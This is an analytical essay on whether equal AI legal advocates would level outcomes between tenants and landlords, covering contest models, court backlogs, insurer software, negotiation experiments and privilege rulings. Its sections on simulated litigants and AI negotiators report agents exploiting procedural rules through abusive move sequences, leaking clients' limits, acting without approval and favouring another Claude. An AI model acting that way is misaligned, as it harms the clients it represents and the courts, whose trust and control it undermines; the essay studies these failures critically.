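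The higher defence costs that employers' lawyers report fit this pattern. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Assisted Pro Se Litigation Requires Early In-House Scrutiny* (2026) reports that some lenders' in-house lawyers are considering asking judges for early guidance in such cases. British property lawyers describe the same burden in landlord-tenant disputes, according to Law360's *Property Lawyers Battle Flood Of AI-Generated Claims*. If companies used equally good AI to check and answer filings, individuals would lose their price advantage, but the gap in stakes would remain.

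### Deals after the judgment

A serious objection to the idea that higher stakes help a side win is that the parties can still bargain after the trial. Suppose the landlord's $50,000 comes from wanting the apartment empty so that it can sell the building, and the right to stay is worth $10,000 to the tenant. If she wins, the landlord can still pay her, say, $30,000 to leave. Both sides know this before the trial, so both fight as if $30,000 were at stake, and with equal AI and even merits each wins half the time.

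In *Asymmetric Stakes in Antitrust Litigation*, Hovenkamp and Salop (2020) conclude from a model of this kind that unequal stakes don't distort results in most private disputes. They do distort results in antitrust cases, where a small company sues a dominant one, because the law forbids some of the deals the two might make after a judgment. *Litigation with Inalienable Judgments* (Hovenkamp and Salop, 2023) extends the argument to other judgments that the parties cannot bargain away.

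*Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) analyzes contests in general and distinguishes players' strength (how much their effort improves their odds), motivation (how much they value the prize) and cunning (how well they bargain). Strength and motivation both affect how hard each side fights when the winner cannot sell the prize, but differences in motivation stop mattering when the prize can be sold. Equal AI advocates would remove most of the difference in strength and perhaps some of the difference in cunning. Motivation would then decide the contest only if the winner cannot sell the prize.

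Once an appeals court publishes a precedent in a tenant's favor, the tenant can't sell it back to the landlord, because other tenants can already rely on it. The landlord's larger stake therefore gives it an advantage in cases that make law, but much less of one in a dispute over a single apartment.

Marco and Walsh (2006), in *Bargaining in the shadow of precedent*, go further and argue that unequal stakes can be irrelevant even when courts set binding precedents. In their model of patent licensing, the parties bargain before any dispute, with the courts in mind. What each side would give up by litigating then offsets the effect of unequal stakes on how often cases go to court and who wins. The argument fits companies that negotiate licences with each other, but not tenants who sign standard leases without bargaining.

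#### When the tenant has more to lose

The stakes can also favour the tenant, since an eviction may cost her much more than it earns the landlord. In the contest model she should then outspend the landlord and usually win, but only if she has the money. If she can spend at most B and AI costs both sides the same, the landlord's best reply leaves her with a chance of

√(B / L)

A tenant with $300 to spend against a landlord with $50,000 at stake wins about 8% of the time. The formula doesn't include the value of her home. It also leaves out the price of AI, because a lower price lets the landlord write more pages too. Her odds would improve only if she had more money or if there were a limit on what the landlord could usefully spend.

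### Does more argument keep paying?

The analysis so far has assumed that ten thousand pages count for more than one thousand. But courts limit the length of many filings, and a limit changes the results greatly. The table shows the chances of winning for a tenant who can spend at most $300.

| | No page limit | Limit of 30 pages each |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI ($100 a page for her, $10 for the landlord) | 2% | 9% |
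| Equal AI ($10 a page for both) | 8% | 50% |

Without AI, a page limit doesn't help the tenant much, because she can afford only 3 of her 30 pages. AI without a limit doesn't help her much either, because the landlord files far more pages than she does. With both, each side fills its 30 pages and she wins half the time, as she should when the merits are even.

A natural ceiling on useful pages would work the same way. Suppose either side can make every useful point in 200 pages. Before AI, neither side gets near that. With AI at $10 a page, a tenant who can afford $2,000 matches the landlord and again wins half the time. If the ceiling were 1,000 pages, neither side would reach it at $10 a page, but both would at $1. Cheaper AI would then help the side with less at stake, contrary to the simple model.

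Much therefore depends on whether the two sides run out of useful arguments. They probably do in a dispute over one month's rent, but they may not in a case about whether a company's software discriminates, where each side can always commission another analysis. A 30-page limit restricts only the length of the filing it covers, so a company can still spend more on expert witnesses, extra motions or a hundred drafts of the same 30 pages.

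Judges can also give less weight to how much each side writes. If writing five times as much makes a side only about 2.2 times as persuasive (the square root of five) instead of five times, the tenant's chance with equal AI rises from 17% to 31%. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, define a just result as one in which the plaintiff's success matches the defendant's true fault. In their model, whether courts achieve this depends on how decisive effort is compared with fault. The Massachusetts Housing Court may have made the parties' effort less decisive by having its staff look into the facts themselves.

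Hirshleifer pointed out that success might depend on the difference between the two sides' efforts, rather than their ratio as in the standard formula. In the first table, the tenant with equal AI is 555 pages behind the landlord. When AI becomes ten times cheaper, she is 5,555 pages behind, though the ratio is the same. A judge swayed by the difference would favour the landlord more as AI got cheaper.

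Limited judge time does not by itself bring outcomes back in line with the merits. A judge who can read only one page in ten from each pile still reads five of the landlord's pages for each of the tenant's. A hurried judge may also decide more erratically, which in Katz's model generally improves the weaker side's chances, whether or not that side deserves to win.

Nobody has tested these models properly against court records. Katz warned that this would be hard because researchers can't observe how close a case was and the cases that reach trial are unusual. The gaps researchers have measured are smaller than the landlord's advantage of 67 percentage points over the tenant in the example. Stronger parties had an average advantage of about five points in state supreme courts, and companies that arbitrated often had an advantage of 15 to 23 points in consumer and employment arbitration. Either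 effort affects outcomes less than the simple formula assumes, or stakes usually differ by less than five to one, or settlements hide part of the effect.

### Will cheap legal work make results cheaper?

Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) make a similar argument without the mathematics in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*. They distinguish the products of legal work, such as motions and contracts, from the results clients want, such as a settled dispute. AI makes the products much cheaper, but they argue that it won't by default make the results cheaper, because of three bottlenecks.

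The first is regulation, because US states ban people without a licence from practising law and define legal practice vaguely. Upsolve, a nonprofit, trained volunteers to help New Yorkers fill in a check-box form for answering debt lawsuits. A trial judge ruled that free speech protected this help, but a federal appeals court threw out the ruling because the judge had applied the wrong test. An AI tool that gave the same help could face the same legal uncertainty. A landlord's law firm can use AI without this worry, so the uncertainty falls mainly on people who have no lawyer.

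The second bottleneck is the contest between the two sides. When both become more productive, each has to do more work to reach the same result. Their main evidence is the history of discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Computers might have made discovery cheaper by making documents easy to search. But there were also far more documents, and each side could use them as a weapon. A party could demand huge numbers of files, or answer a narrow request with a mountain of irrelevant ones. (Lawyers did this on paper as well. One side printed its documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper to make them hard to read.)

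Large companies reported that their average spending on major lawsuits rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. An association of defence lawyers estimated that parties hand over more than a thousand pages for every page a jury sees. The rules tie the amount of discovery to what a case needs, so judges may allow broader requests as the cost of each document falls.

The third bottleneck is people, because judges have to decide cases and clients have to understand the contracts they sign. The law professor Yonathan Arbel, whom Curl and colleagues cite, roughly estimates that AI will multiply the volume of litigation by two to five. Courts could respond by deciding more slowly, delegating more or making it harder to sue. As technology made debt collection lawsuits cheap to file, their number grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, and some courts began running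 "judgeless courtrooms" with loose rules of evidence.

#### How strong is the argument?

The discovery evidence is weaker than it looks. The companies supplied their own figures, which cover eight years ending in 2008 and include every cause of rising legal bills. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is limited and that nobody can say with confidence how digital documents affected costs.

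Some lawyers would also say the extra work is worthwhile. Merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 pages between 1996 and 2016, and the law professor John Coates attributes the growth to new legal risks the parties needed to cover. Curl and colleagues reply that German contracts seem to serve their purpose with fewer words. They add that litigants often win concessions by making litigation expensive, which doesn't improve anyone's arguments.

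The argument is strongest for disputes that both sides already fight hard. It is much weaker for a tenant who would otherwise default, because there is no contest until she responds. Drafting a will isn't a contest either, as Curl and colleagues acknowledge. AI could also cut costs unrelated to arguing cases. In a 2017 survey, lawyers in small practices did only 2.3 hours of billable work in an eight-hour day and spent much of the rest finding clients and chasing payment.

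Making results fairer and making them cheaper are different goals. In the first table, equal AI improves the tenant's chances but makes the case about seven times more expensive for the two sides combined. A city that wanted more equal outcomes might have to accept the higher cost or restrict how much either side can do.

Some proposed reforms would reduce the parties' control over a case. A judge can appoint one neutral expert, paid by both sides, to avoid a contest between experts each side has hired, or name an official to manage discovery. Other reforms would change how legal services are regulated. Arizona dropped its limits on who may own a law firm, and the number of businesses authorized under the new rules grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah began a similar experiment but later tightened its conditions, and the number of authorized businesses there fell from 39 to 11.

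### Simulated litigants

*LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulates a court to study how AI litigants behave when litigation is a game to be won. Each side chooses from 13 moves, such as requesting documents, filing a motion or offering to settle. A program applies the procedural rules, and a simulated judge, either permissive or strict, makes the rulings. Badhe compared four kinds of player: simple hand-written rules, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a system that learned by trial and error, and a combination of the last two.

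Some players found sequences of individually legal moves that were harmful in combination. In one sequence, a player repeatedly made moderate document requests, each too small to bring a penalty, and made settlement offers as the other side's costs rose. This resembles the discovery battles that Curl and colleagues describe.

However, the hand-written rules, which put the most cost pressure on opponents, won only 25% of their games, counting a settlement as half a win. The system that learned by trial and error applied far less pressure and won 74%.

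Badhe's simulation is weak evidence about real courts. He rewarded the learning system for adding to its opponent's burden, so he partly built in the behaviour he was looking for. The simulated rules are crude, GPT-4o is far behind today's models, and Badhe did not check his results against real cases. He also varied the players and the judges but not how much each side had at stake, which is what the contest model depends on.

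His figures don't support his conclusion that stricter sanctions reliably reduced the harmful tactics. The average score for those tactics was 24.6 when the judge was least inclined to punish and 25.7 when the judge was most inclined. The simulation does illustrate that a judge who checks each step separately can miss the harm in the whole sequence.

### How courts ration attention

Courts are already short of time. In US federal courts, people without lawyers account for 59% of the recent growth in civil cases, according to The Decoder. Colorado's federal court expects civil filings to double to 7,000 in 2026, according to Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026), though immigration petitions are also driving that increase.

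In Britain, claims against employers rose 39% in a year and the backlog of individual claims reached 64,000 in March, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. By the end of June the backlog was about 70,000. EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) reports that judges there suspect AI makes claims more complicated but call the evidence anecdotal. Guy and Tomlinson (2026), in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, ask the same question about AI's effect on challenges to government decisions, and note that more cases can be a good sign if they mean people find the system easier to use.

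When judges' time is scarce, courts have to decide whose cases get it. Each method affects people with small stakes differently.

#### Fees and costs

A filing fee is the simplest way to filter out weak claims. In the contest model, a lawsuit is worth the stake multiplied by the square of the chance of winning. Suppose a customer claims $10,000 from a company that has $50,000 at stake, and both have equal AI. If the merits are even, her lawsuit is worth $278, which is less than the $405 federal fee, so she would not sue. If her case is strong enough to give her a 44% chance of winning, it is worth $1,975, so she would pay the fee. But the fee would also stop a customer with an equally strong claim for $1,000, because her lawsuit would be worth only about $5, and a waiver would help her only if she were poor enough to qualify.

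English courts can also make the loser pay the winner's lawyers. *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation* (So, 2026) reports calls for judges to use this power against poor AI-written claims. Robert Buckland, a former Lord Chancellor, said AI had changed the "economics of litigation".

Making every loser pay the winner's legal costs would deter good claims too. If the customer and the company spent as much as before, the customer with the strong $10,000 case would lose about $3,800 on average by suing, because she would owe the company's much larger legal bill more than half the time. Orders that punish only abusive claims avoid this problem, but they don't always deter such claims. The man whom a US judge ordered to pay $66,000 after he cited invented cases has appealed. Strom reports that at least two other people have sued one of the same defendants since he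 threatened that more lawsuits would follow.

#### Limits on filings

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on managing AI output, lists limits US courts already use. Appeal briefs have a maximum length. Lawyers must certify with their signature that a filing has support in fact and law. People with a record of abusive lawsuits need a judge's permission to file new ones without a lawyer.

Length limits treat the two sides most evenly, as the 30-page example suggests. Permission rules fall almost entirely on people without lawyers, and they take up judges' time because each request has to be assessed. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes slowing the processing of filings without judging their content, while legally counting each one as filed on the day it arrives. Nobody would miss a deadline because of the queue, but someone who needed the money quickly would still have to wait.

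Courts can also enforce demanding legal tests more strictly. *UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims* (Dino, 2026) reports that British employment tribunals issued guidance in June 2026 stressing how hard it is to get interim relief, an order that can keep a dismissed worker's pay going until the hearing. Stricter enforcement saves judges from hearing many urgent requests, but it most affects workers who can't afford to wait, and that disadvantage is the one an AI advocate is least able to remove.

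Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that U.S. federal judicial officials are close to shelving their effort to write rules about AI itself, partly because they can't agree on how to define AI and worry about the burden on lawyers.

#### Checking what is real

Some tribunals worry more about whether they can believe filings than about how many they receive. The UK tribunal that hears immigration appeals warned that AI's ability to generate documents could be an "existential threat" to the system's integrity (Rose, 2026, *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns*). If judges trust documents less, a refugee with one genuine letter from home loses more than a company whose records come from an audited database. Giving both sides equally capable AI advocates wouldn't make the letter easier to verify.

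#### More judges, or AI for the judges

Courts could also use AI to keep up. An early report suggests that AI is helping Brazilian courts resolve cases faster, and the Default Assistant might do the same for debt cases in Los Angeles. A tool that finds the important points in a long filing would also make filing more text help the richer side less. But a summary that gave each argument space in proportion to its length would preserve the landlord's advantage shown in the first table.

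*Flow-by-Flow* warns that an overloaded judge who let AI draft decisions without checking them would introduce errors into them. Curl and colleagues oppose replacing judges with AI, but they see a case for AI arbitration if both sides freely choose it, for example when a debtor prefers a quick answer to years of waiting. Most consumers don't choose arbitration freely, though, and the company that wrote the contract would probably also choose the AI.

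Hiring more judges would help without shutting anyone out. Arbel calculated that moving all US funding for civil legal aid, about $2.7 billion, to the federal courts would increase their capacity by 30% at most. He thinks the courts would need to double their capacity, and the move would take money from the lawyers who now represent poor tenants.

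## Would the two sides' AI advocates stay equally capable?

The claim that equal AI advocates would equalize outcomes assumes that the advocates start equal and stay equal. Both sides would need models of similar strength, enough money to run them for as long as the case lasts, and equally good information to give them. Each side would also need to confide in its AI without the other side reading the conversation.

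### What a weaker model costs

In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let AI agents trade its employees' belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 volunteers each received $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then listed the goods, haggled and closed deals without checking back with them, and the volunteers exchanged the goods in person.

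The company ran the market four times and carried out the trades from only one run. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person was equally likely to get Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. When the same item sold in more than one run, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for it on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large, since half of all items sold for $12 or less. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was.

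The volunteers hardly noticed the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance would often produce. Few people would notice a $2 difference on a used book, but a tenant who settles for several hundred dollars too little might not notice either, because she has nothing to compare her settlement with.

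A corporate landlord with 500 settlements a year can try two AI models on half its cases each and keep whichever does better, which a tenant with one case can't do. The landlord also has more reason to pay for the better model. Suppose that model costs $200 a month and improves each settlement by $50. A landlords' law firm with 100 settlements a month would gain $5,000, but a tenant with one case would spend $200 to gain $50. Charging by the case would fix this, if AI companies chose to do it. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin expects the best legal technology to be expensive and aimed at frequent litigants and large firms.

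#### Does the stronger model always win?

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between AI buyers and sellers, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew the demand for the product, and the seller did not. Among models from the same company, the stronger model got more of the gains from the deal. Against a seller using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the gains, and a buyer using the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. The weakest group of models also agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did.

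The ranking was less reliable for models from different companies. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models, the worst result of any top model. A tenant therefore couldn't be sure of matching her landlord's AI by picking one that scored as high on general tests.

Even when both sides used the same model, the buyer's average share of the gains was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. If models have similar biases when they negotiate over rent or injuries, giving both sides the same AI could favour landlords or tenants, depending on which AI they used. A landlord that chose the system for both sides would have a reason to pick one that favoured landlords.

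The earlier study *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used models that are now old. Stronger models generally did better as both buyers and sellers, but the choice of seller model mattered more. The average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across sellers when the weakest model was buying, but by only 2.6 points across buyers when the weakest model was selling. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which may have given a good model more information to use. The landlord or employer is likewise the better-informed side in most disputes over rent or wages.

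In Project Deal, people could not make up for a weak model by telling it to be tough. Agents with aggressive instructions did no better once Anthropic accounted for their owners' higher asking prices. But in Liang and Xu's experiment, the researchers' instructions about how patient each AI should be explained 90% of the differences in the split that their design produced. A tenant who needs money now could therefore tell her AI to bargain as if she could wait. Both AIs in the experiment knew and accepted the stated patience, though, and a landlord who has seen her miss two payments might not believe it.

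### What the client can tell it

In *Project Swap* (2026), Anthropic's second and more controlled trading experiment, employees in six offices swapped books through AI agents after a chat of about five minutes. Each person also ranked ten books, which let Anthropic test how well the agent knew their taste. Given any two of the books, the agent picked the one its person preferred 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented. In Project Deal, one agent had bought its owner the same snowboard he already had.

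A landlord's AI can work from the landlord's own records, while a tenant's AI needs her to remember which month the heating failed. A good AI advocate would ask her for that month and for photographs of the mould and the notice on her door. She would then have to follow its advice, which might mean writing to the landlord before she stops paying rent.

Two clients can also get very different amounts of work from the same model. A law firm can have it write an argument fifty times, criticize each version and keep the best, while someone on a free account may reach her usage limit after a few drafts. A client with equal access to the model may still be unable to afford an expert witness.

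### The insurer's memory

Even if both sides use the same model, a company that has settled ten thousand similar claims has the advantage of knowing what they usually cost. Stanford law professors Engstrom and Engstrom argue in *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field* that this knowledge will make legal technology favour frequent litigants, at least in the near to medium term. They wrote before ChatGPT, but their argument does not depend on how good the software is.

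Their clearest example is Colossus, a program that most large American property and casualty insurers have used to price injury claims. Before Colossus, an adjuster typically multiplied the medical bills by two or three, then adjusted the result based on experience. With Colossus, the adjuster enters the injury, the treatment, whether fault is clear, and even the names of the claimant's lawyer and doctor. The program scores the claim's severity by comparing it with a large database, then converts the score into a settlement range using figures specific to the insurer. At some insurers, adjusters need a supervisor's permission to offer more.

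The consulting firm McKinsey, which helped Allstate introduce its new claims program, found that payments fell by about 20% on claims that Colossus priced. Part of that drop may be fair, because the Engstroms think the software probably reduced payments on fraudulent claims, and it made offers more consistent. But critics say that some insurers tuned it to produce low offers, for instance by cutting every result by 10% to 20%. A former Allstate manager testified that when she helped build the database for Kentucky, the company told her to leave out jury awards and any settlement above $50,000. Regulators later investigated Allstate and settled with it for $10 million in 2010. They required Allstate to change how it handled claims but found no systematic underpayment.

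Claimants could not check whether the offers were fair. The law professor Stephen Yeazell, whom the Engstroms quote, points out that Americans can easily look up the price of a ten-year-old car but not of a broken leg and three weeks of lost work. Their lawyers could have rejected the low offers together and gone to trial, but in two decades they never did. Some firms can't take cases to trial, and many clients need the money quickly. The median jury award in a car-accident case was also small, at $17,000 in 2005, of which the lawyer would get about $5,500. AI advocates that made trials much cheaper would make more of these cases worth taking to trial, though not for clients who can't wait.

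Walmart went beyond pricing and worked with a law firm and a software company on tools that draft routine court papers and predict how a case will end and what it will cost. Good predictions make it easier to settle strong claims and fight weak ones, as Galanter expected repeat players to do. The Engstroms call this strategy the "litigation of losers". It can lower damages in later cases, because judges in many states decide whether an award is reasonable by comparing it with past awards for similar injuries. If mostly weak claims reach a verdict, the awards used for comparison will be low, even for a later plaintiff with a strong claim.

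The Engstroms acknowledge some limits to their argument. A company that knows what a claim is worth sometimes gains by sharing that information, because the claimant may then settle without a costly fight. Claimants also know something about past settlements. Allstate achieved its 20% fall against people who mostly had no comparable tool. A claimant whose AI can search published verdicts would be harder to underpay.

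#### Could a shared service remember for everyone?

The most hopeful reply to the Engstroms is that a single AI service could serve more claimants than any one insurer deals with. Each user might have only one case, but the service would have handled thousands like it, giving one-shotters something close to a repeat player's experience. It would also have information that court records miss, because about half of injury claims in which the claimant has a lawyer settle before anyone files a lawsuit.

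Suppose settlements for a certain neck injury average $10,000, with a standard deviation of $4,000. Just a hundred reported settlements would be enough to estimate the average to within about $800. A claimant with a typical injury and an offer of $7,000 would then know to ask for more.

But the reports would show only what people accepted. If the insurers had cut all their offers by 20%, the hundred settlements would average $8,000, and that would look normal. To detect the cut, the service would also need trial verdicts or settlements from before it began, both of which insurers have.

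The service would also have to find out how each dispute ended. Users often give a chatbot their question but not the result, so they would have to come back and report how much they received, which some settlements forbid. The service would need their permission to use this information to help other people, and it might also sell it to insurers.

Public databases would avoid some of these problems. Yeazell has proposed one that would list the damages claimed and the amount paid in each settlement, and Nora Engstrom has suggested requiring injury lawyers who work for a share of the award to disclose more. The Engstroms doubt that either will happen soon. Many cases end with a notice of dismissal that doesn't mention money, and even public court records are often expensive and awkward to get. The Engstroms also consider a government-funded prediction tool, but the courts lack the settlement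 data to build one. A voluntary pool would require no new law, but many claimants would have to take part.

Eviction agreements are an easier place to start because many of them are in court files. The Philadelphia study of these agreements was able to match standard forms to the lawyers who used them. An AI service with the same records could tell a tenant in the courthouse hallway which terms her landlord's lawyer had dropped for other tenants.

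### Evidence on the other side's computers

In large lawsuits, many companies use software to find the documents they must hand over in discovery. Lawyers label a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns from the sample and sorts the rest. According to the Engstroms, the general view is that well-run software finds about as many of the relevant documents as human readers, includes fewer irrelevant ones and costs far less.

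The company's lawyers usually do the labelling, which gives them a great deal of control over what the other side sees. If they mark one damaging kind of memo as irrelevant, the software may hold back every memo like it. They can also set it to hand over only documents it rates as almost certainly relevant. Suppose a company has 1,000 relevant documents and hands over 500, of which 490 are relevant. The result looks careful because 98% of it is relevant, but 510 relevant documents are missing. The plaintiff's AI could read all 500 in minutes and might notice that an email thread breaks off, but it would have no access to the missing documents.

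A judge can order the company to disclose the sample. Companies object that this would reveal their lawyers' thinking, and newer software that keeps learning during the search is harder to check afterwards. The Engstroms still think discovery could become more open than it was with paper documents, if judges supervise it closely and let plaintiffs ask for more as searching gets cheaper.

If judges allow no more discovery than before, the company keeps what it saves on searching documents. Under the settlement formula, each $10,000 that only the company saves lowers the midpoint of the settlement range by $5,000. Equally capable AI advocates would not prevent this, because a tenant or an injured customer has few documents to search and so little to save.

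### Rules on who may give legal advice

State rules against practising law without a licence could also make the help unequal, because they create legal risk for companies that offer AI directly to tenants but hardly affect a law firm's use of AI. A company can reduce that risk by making its product vaguer, for example by having it explain what a defence is without advising the tenant to use it. A tenant and a law firm could then get very different help from the same underlying model.

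Opponents can use these rules too. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in Chicago in March 2026, an insurer accused OpenAI of practising law without a licence because ChatGPT had helped a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had settled. If such lawsuits succeed, AI companies will have reason to make their chatbots more cautious with people who have no lawyer.

There is also a case for some regulation. DoNotPay, a consumer service marketed as a robot lawyer, helped overturn more than 100,000 traffic fines, according to Gilbert + Tobin. But in 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices false advertising, made the company pay $193,000 because it had never tested whether the service's work was as good as a lawyer's. A rule requiring evidence of quality would protect tenants better than one that kept useful advice from them.

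### Can the other side read the chat?

What a client tells her lawyer to get legal advice is normally privileged, so the other side can't demand it. Two federal court rulings from February 2026 treated conversations with AI differently.

In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff of New York ruled that prosecutors could see documents that an executive charged with fraud had created with Claude while preparing his defence. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that the executive had no good reason to expect secrecy under Anthropic's privacy policy. The executive's lawyers also had not told him to use Claude.

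In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan judge ruled that a woman suing without a lawyer did not have to hand over records of her AI use. He treated the records as work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit, which the other side usually can't obtain. He reasoned that typing something into ChatGPT was not the same as disclosing it to her opponent.

The Michigan reasoning would help a tenant who uses a chatbot to prepare for a hearing. It might not cover what she asked in January, when the boiler had just failed and nobody was planning a lawsuit. If she wrote then that she had never told the landlord about the boiler, his lawyer might be able to use it against her. If the landlord asked his own lawyer an equally awkward question that January, the answer would normally stay secret. Other courts don't have to follow either ruling.

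Deleting a chat with an AI may not erase it. In May 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that its users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others. A tenant who worries about this may not tell her AI the facts that hurt her case most, and it will then prepare her for a stronger case than she has.

### Whose side is the AI on?

An advocate should also keep its client's secrets and stay within her instructions. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested AI negotiators against the duties that American law imposes on human agents, in scenarios that included refunds, hospital bills and disputes with landlords. Across 17 models that anyone can download, 48% of the agreements involved at least one breach, such as accepting less than the client's minimum, acting without her approval or revealing something private.

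The AI negotiators often revealed the client's limit. In a dispute with an internet company, one asked for a $165 credit and mentioned in the same message that it needed at least $145. It got $145. To measure the effect of such leaks, Liu used a simple hand-written program that normally won 70% of the best possible gain for its client. When Liu added one sentence revealing the client's limit, the program won nothing.

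These results are probably worse than a user of a leading commercial AI would get today. The opponent in the test was a script that always exploited a leak, which current AI negotiators often fail to do. Liu also did not test the leading companies' best models, and he ran the models he did test with little or no step-by-step reasoning. But even the best of them broke a duty in 18% of its agreements. A landlord's law firm can have someone check the AI's messages before they go out, while most tenants would have to trust the AI.

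A capable and discreet AI might still have divided loyalties. A law firm is not allowed to represent both sides in the same lawsuit, but it is unclear whether any similar rule binds an AI company. In Project Deal, Claude negotiated for every buyer and every seller. One seller's agent wrote that it loved the idea of some ping-pong balls going to "a fellow Claude". The exchange was playful and the balls cost $3, but a seller's representative should not care which AI the buyer uses.

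The company behind the AI could also favour one side, even if the model is unbiased. It decides which model free users get, how long they can run it, what the model refuses to do and whether to use their chats to improve products for landlords. Landlords' law firms are likely to be its more valuable customers. But a single supplier could make parity easier by giving both sides the same model and the same amount of use.

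Liu cites legal scholars who argue that AI agents should be designed as fiduciaries, which must put their client's interests first. Clients would struggle to enforce that duty themselves, since the volunteers in Project Deal barely noticed when they had the weaker agent. Independent testers could check for a gap by running the tenants' and landlords' versions of a product on the same disputes and publishing the difference in results.

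## Does balanced advocacy make judges decide more accurately?

Equal advocates could be worth having even if landlords still won most of the time. A judge who hears only one side argued well will sometimes get the case wrong, and a second good advocate might supply the missing facts. Economists have worked out when a second advocate should help, and researchers have tested parts of the theory on people and on AI systems.

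### When two partisans reveal the truth

The classic argument that competing advocates can lead a judge to the right decision comes from Paul Milgrom and John Roberts in 1986. Suppose the law entitles a tenant to a $900 rent reduction for a broken boiler, and a naive judge believes whatever either side proves without wondering what they have left out. If she is leaning towards $400, the tenant gains by proving another week without heat. If she is leaning towards $1,200, the landlord gains by proving that a repairman came. One side always has something useful left to prove until she settles on $900, so she gets the right answer without knowing much about boilers or lawyers' tactics.

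This works only if the two sides want opposite things, both know the facts, and each can prove them but can't forge proof. Being able to prove the facts is the hardest condition to meet. If the only record of the breakdown is the landlord's repair log, the tenant can't persuade the judge to change the $400 figure. A shrewder judge would ask why the landlord hadn't produced the log and assume the worst, but only if she knew it existed. The tenant's AI advocate could tell the judge that landlords normally keep one and ask her to order its release.

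Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who listens to two self-interested parties. Listening worked better even when the arbitrator was, on average, as well informed as the parties. An arbitrator who listens can put the burden of proof on the side more likely to have the evidence, and then learn from that side's silence.

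### Why not hire one neutral investigator?

In *Advocates* (1999), Dewatripont and Tirole gave a different reason to prefer partisans: they are easier to motivate. Suppose there may be one piece of evidence for the tenant and one for the landlord. Looking for each costs $20 and succeeds half the time. The court can't see how hard an investigator worked, so it pays her only when her findings lead to a clear ruling for one side.

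If she looks for one piece of evidence, she has a 50% chance of being paid. Her chance is still 50% if she looks for both, because a quarter of the time she finds nothing and a quarter of the time she finds both pieces, which cancel out. She therefore skips the second search, which would cost her $20.

Suppose the court hires two advocates and pays each $80 if her side clearly wins. When both search, each wins a quarter of the time and earns $20 on average, which just covers her costs. A slightly larger prize would lead both to search.

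This example assumes that the court can't pay for evidence directly. Kim (2014), in *Partisan Advocates*, extended the theory to contracts that can reward the information itself, and concluded that partisan agents cost less than impartial ones. In real lawsuits, each side's reward is whatever it has at stake. A tenant with $60 at stake would not spend $20 on a search that gave her a one-in-four chance of winning, but she would if AI cut the cost to $2.

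Partisans also choose which evidence to show. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a judge who averages all the evidence she collects with one who sees only the best evidence from each side. The parties know more, but the judge is neutral, and neither method is always better.

An invented example shows why balance matters here. A leak did $1,000 of damage, and honest repair estimates are equally likely to fall anywhere from $500 to $1,500. Each side collects estimates and shows the judge only its favourite, and she takes the midpoint. These are the average results:

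| Estimates collected (tenant, landlord) | Tenant shows | Landlord shows | Judge awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | $1,000 | $600 | $800 |
| 9 and 9 | $1,400 | $600 | $1,000 |
| 9 and 81 | $1,400 | $512 | $956 |

When both sides search equally hard, their exaggerations cancel out. In the last row the landlord again collects nine times as many estimates as the tenant, but the award is only $44 too low, because honest estimates can't go below $500. Without that floor, the award would keep falling as he searched more.

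### What happens in the laboratory

Experiments with volunteers suggest that the best procedure depends on who knows what. In 1972 John Thibaut and colleagues presented a case to some participants through two opposing speakers and to others through one. Participants' existing opinions influenced their decisions less when they heard two speakers.

In 2000 Michael Block and colleagues compared a passive referee, who left the questioning to the parties, with one who ran the investigation. In each dispute one party deserved to lose, and a hidden fact would show which one. The investigating referee was more accurate when only that party knew the fact, but the passive referee was more accurate when the other party had a clue about it. A tenant's AI advocate could often supply such a clue, for example by pointing out that the city keeps records of heating complaints.

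Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, looked at the disputes in which the hidden fact was never revealed. Even in these disputes, the investigating referees were more accurate than the passive ones, contrary to Shin's theory. The passive referees were more inclined to split the money equally.

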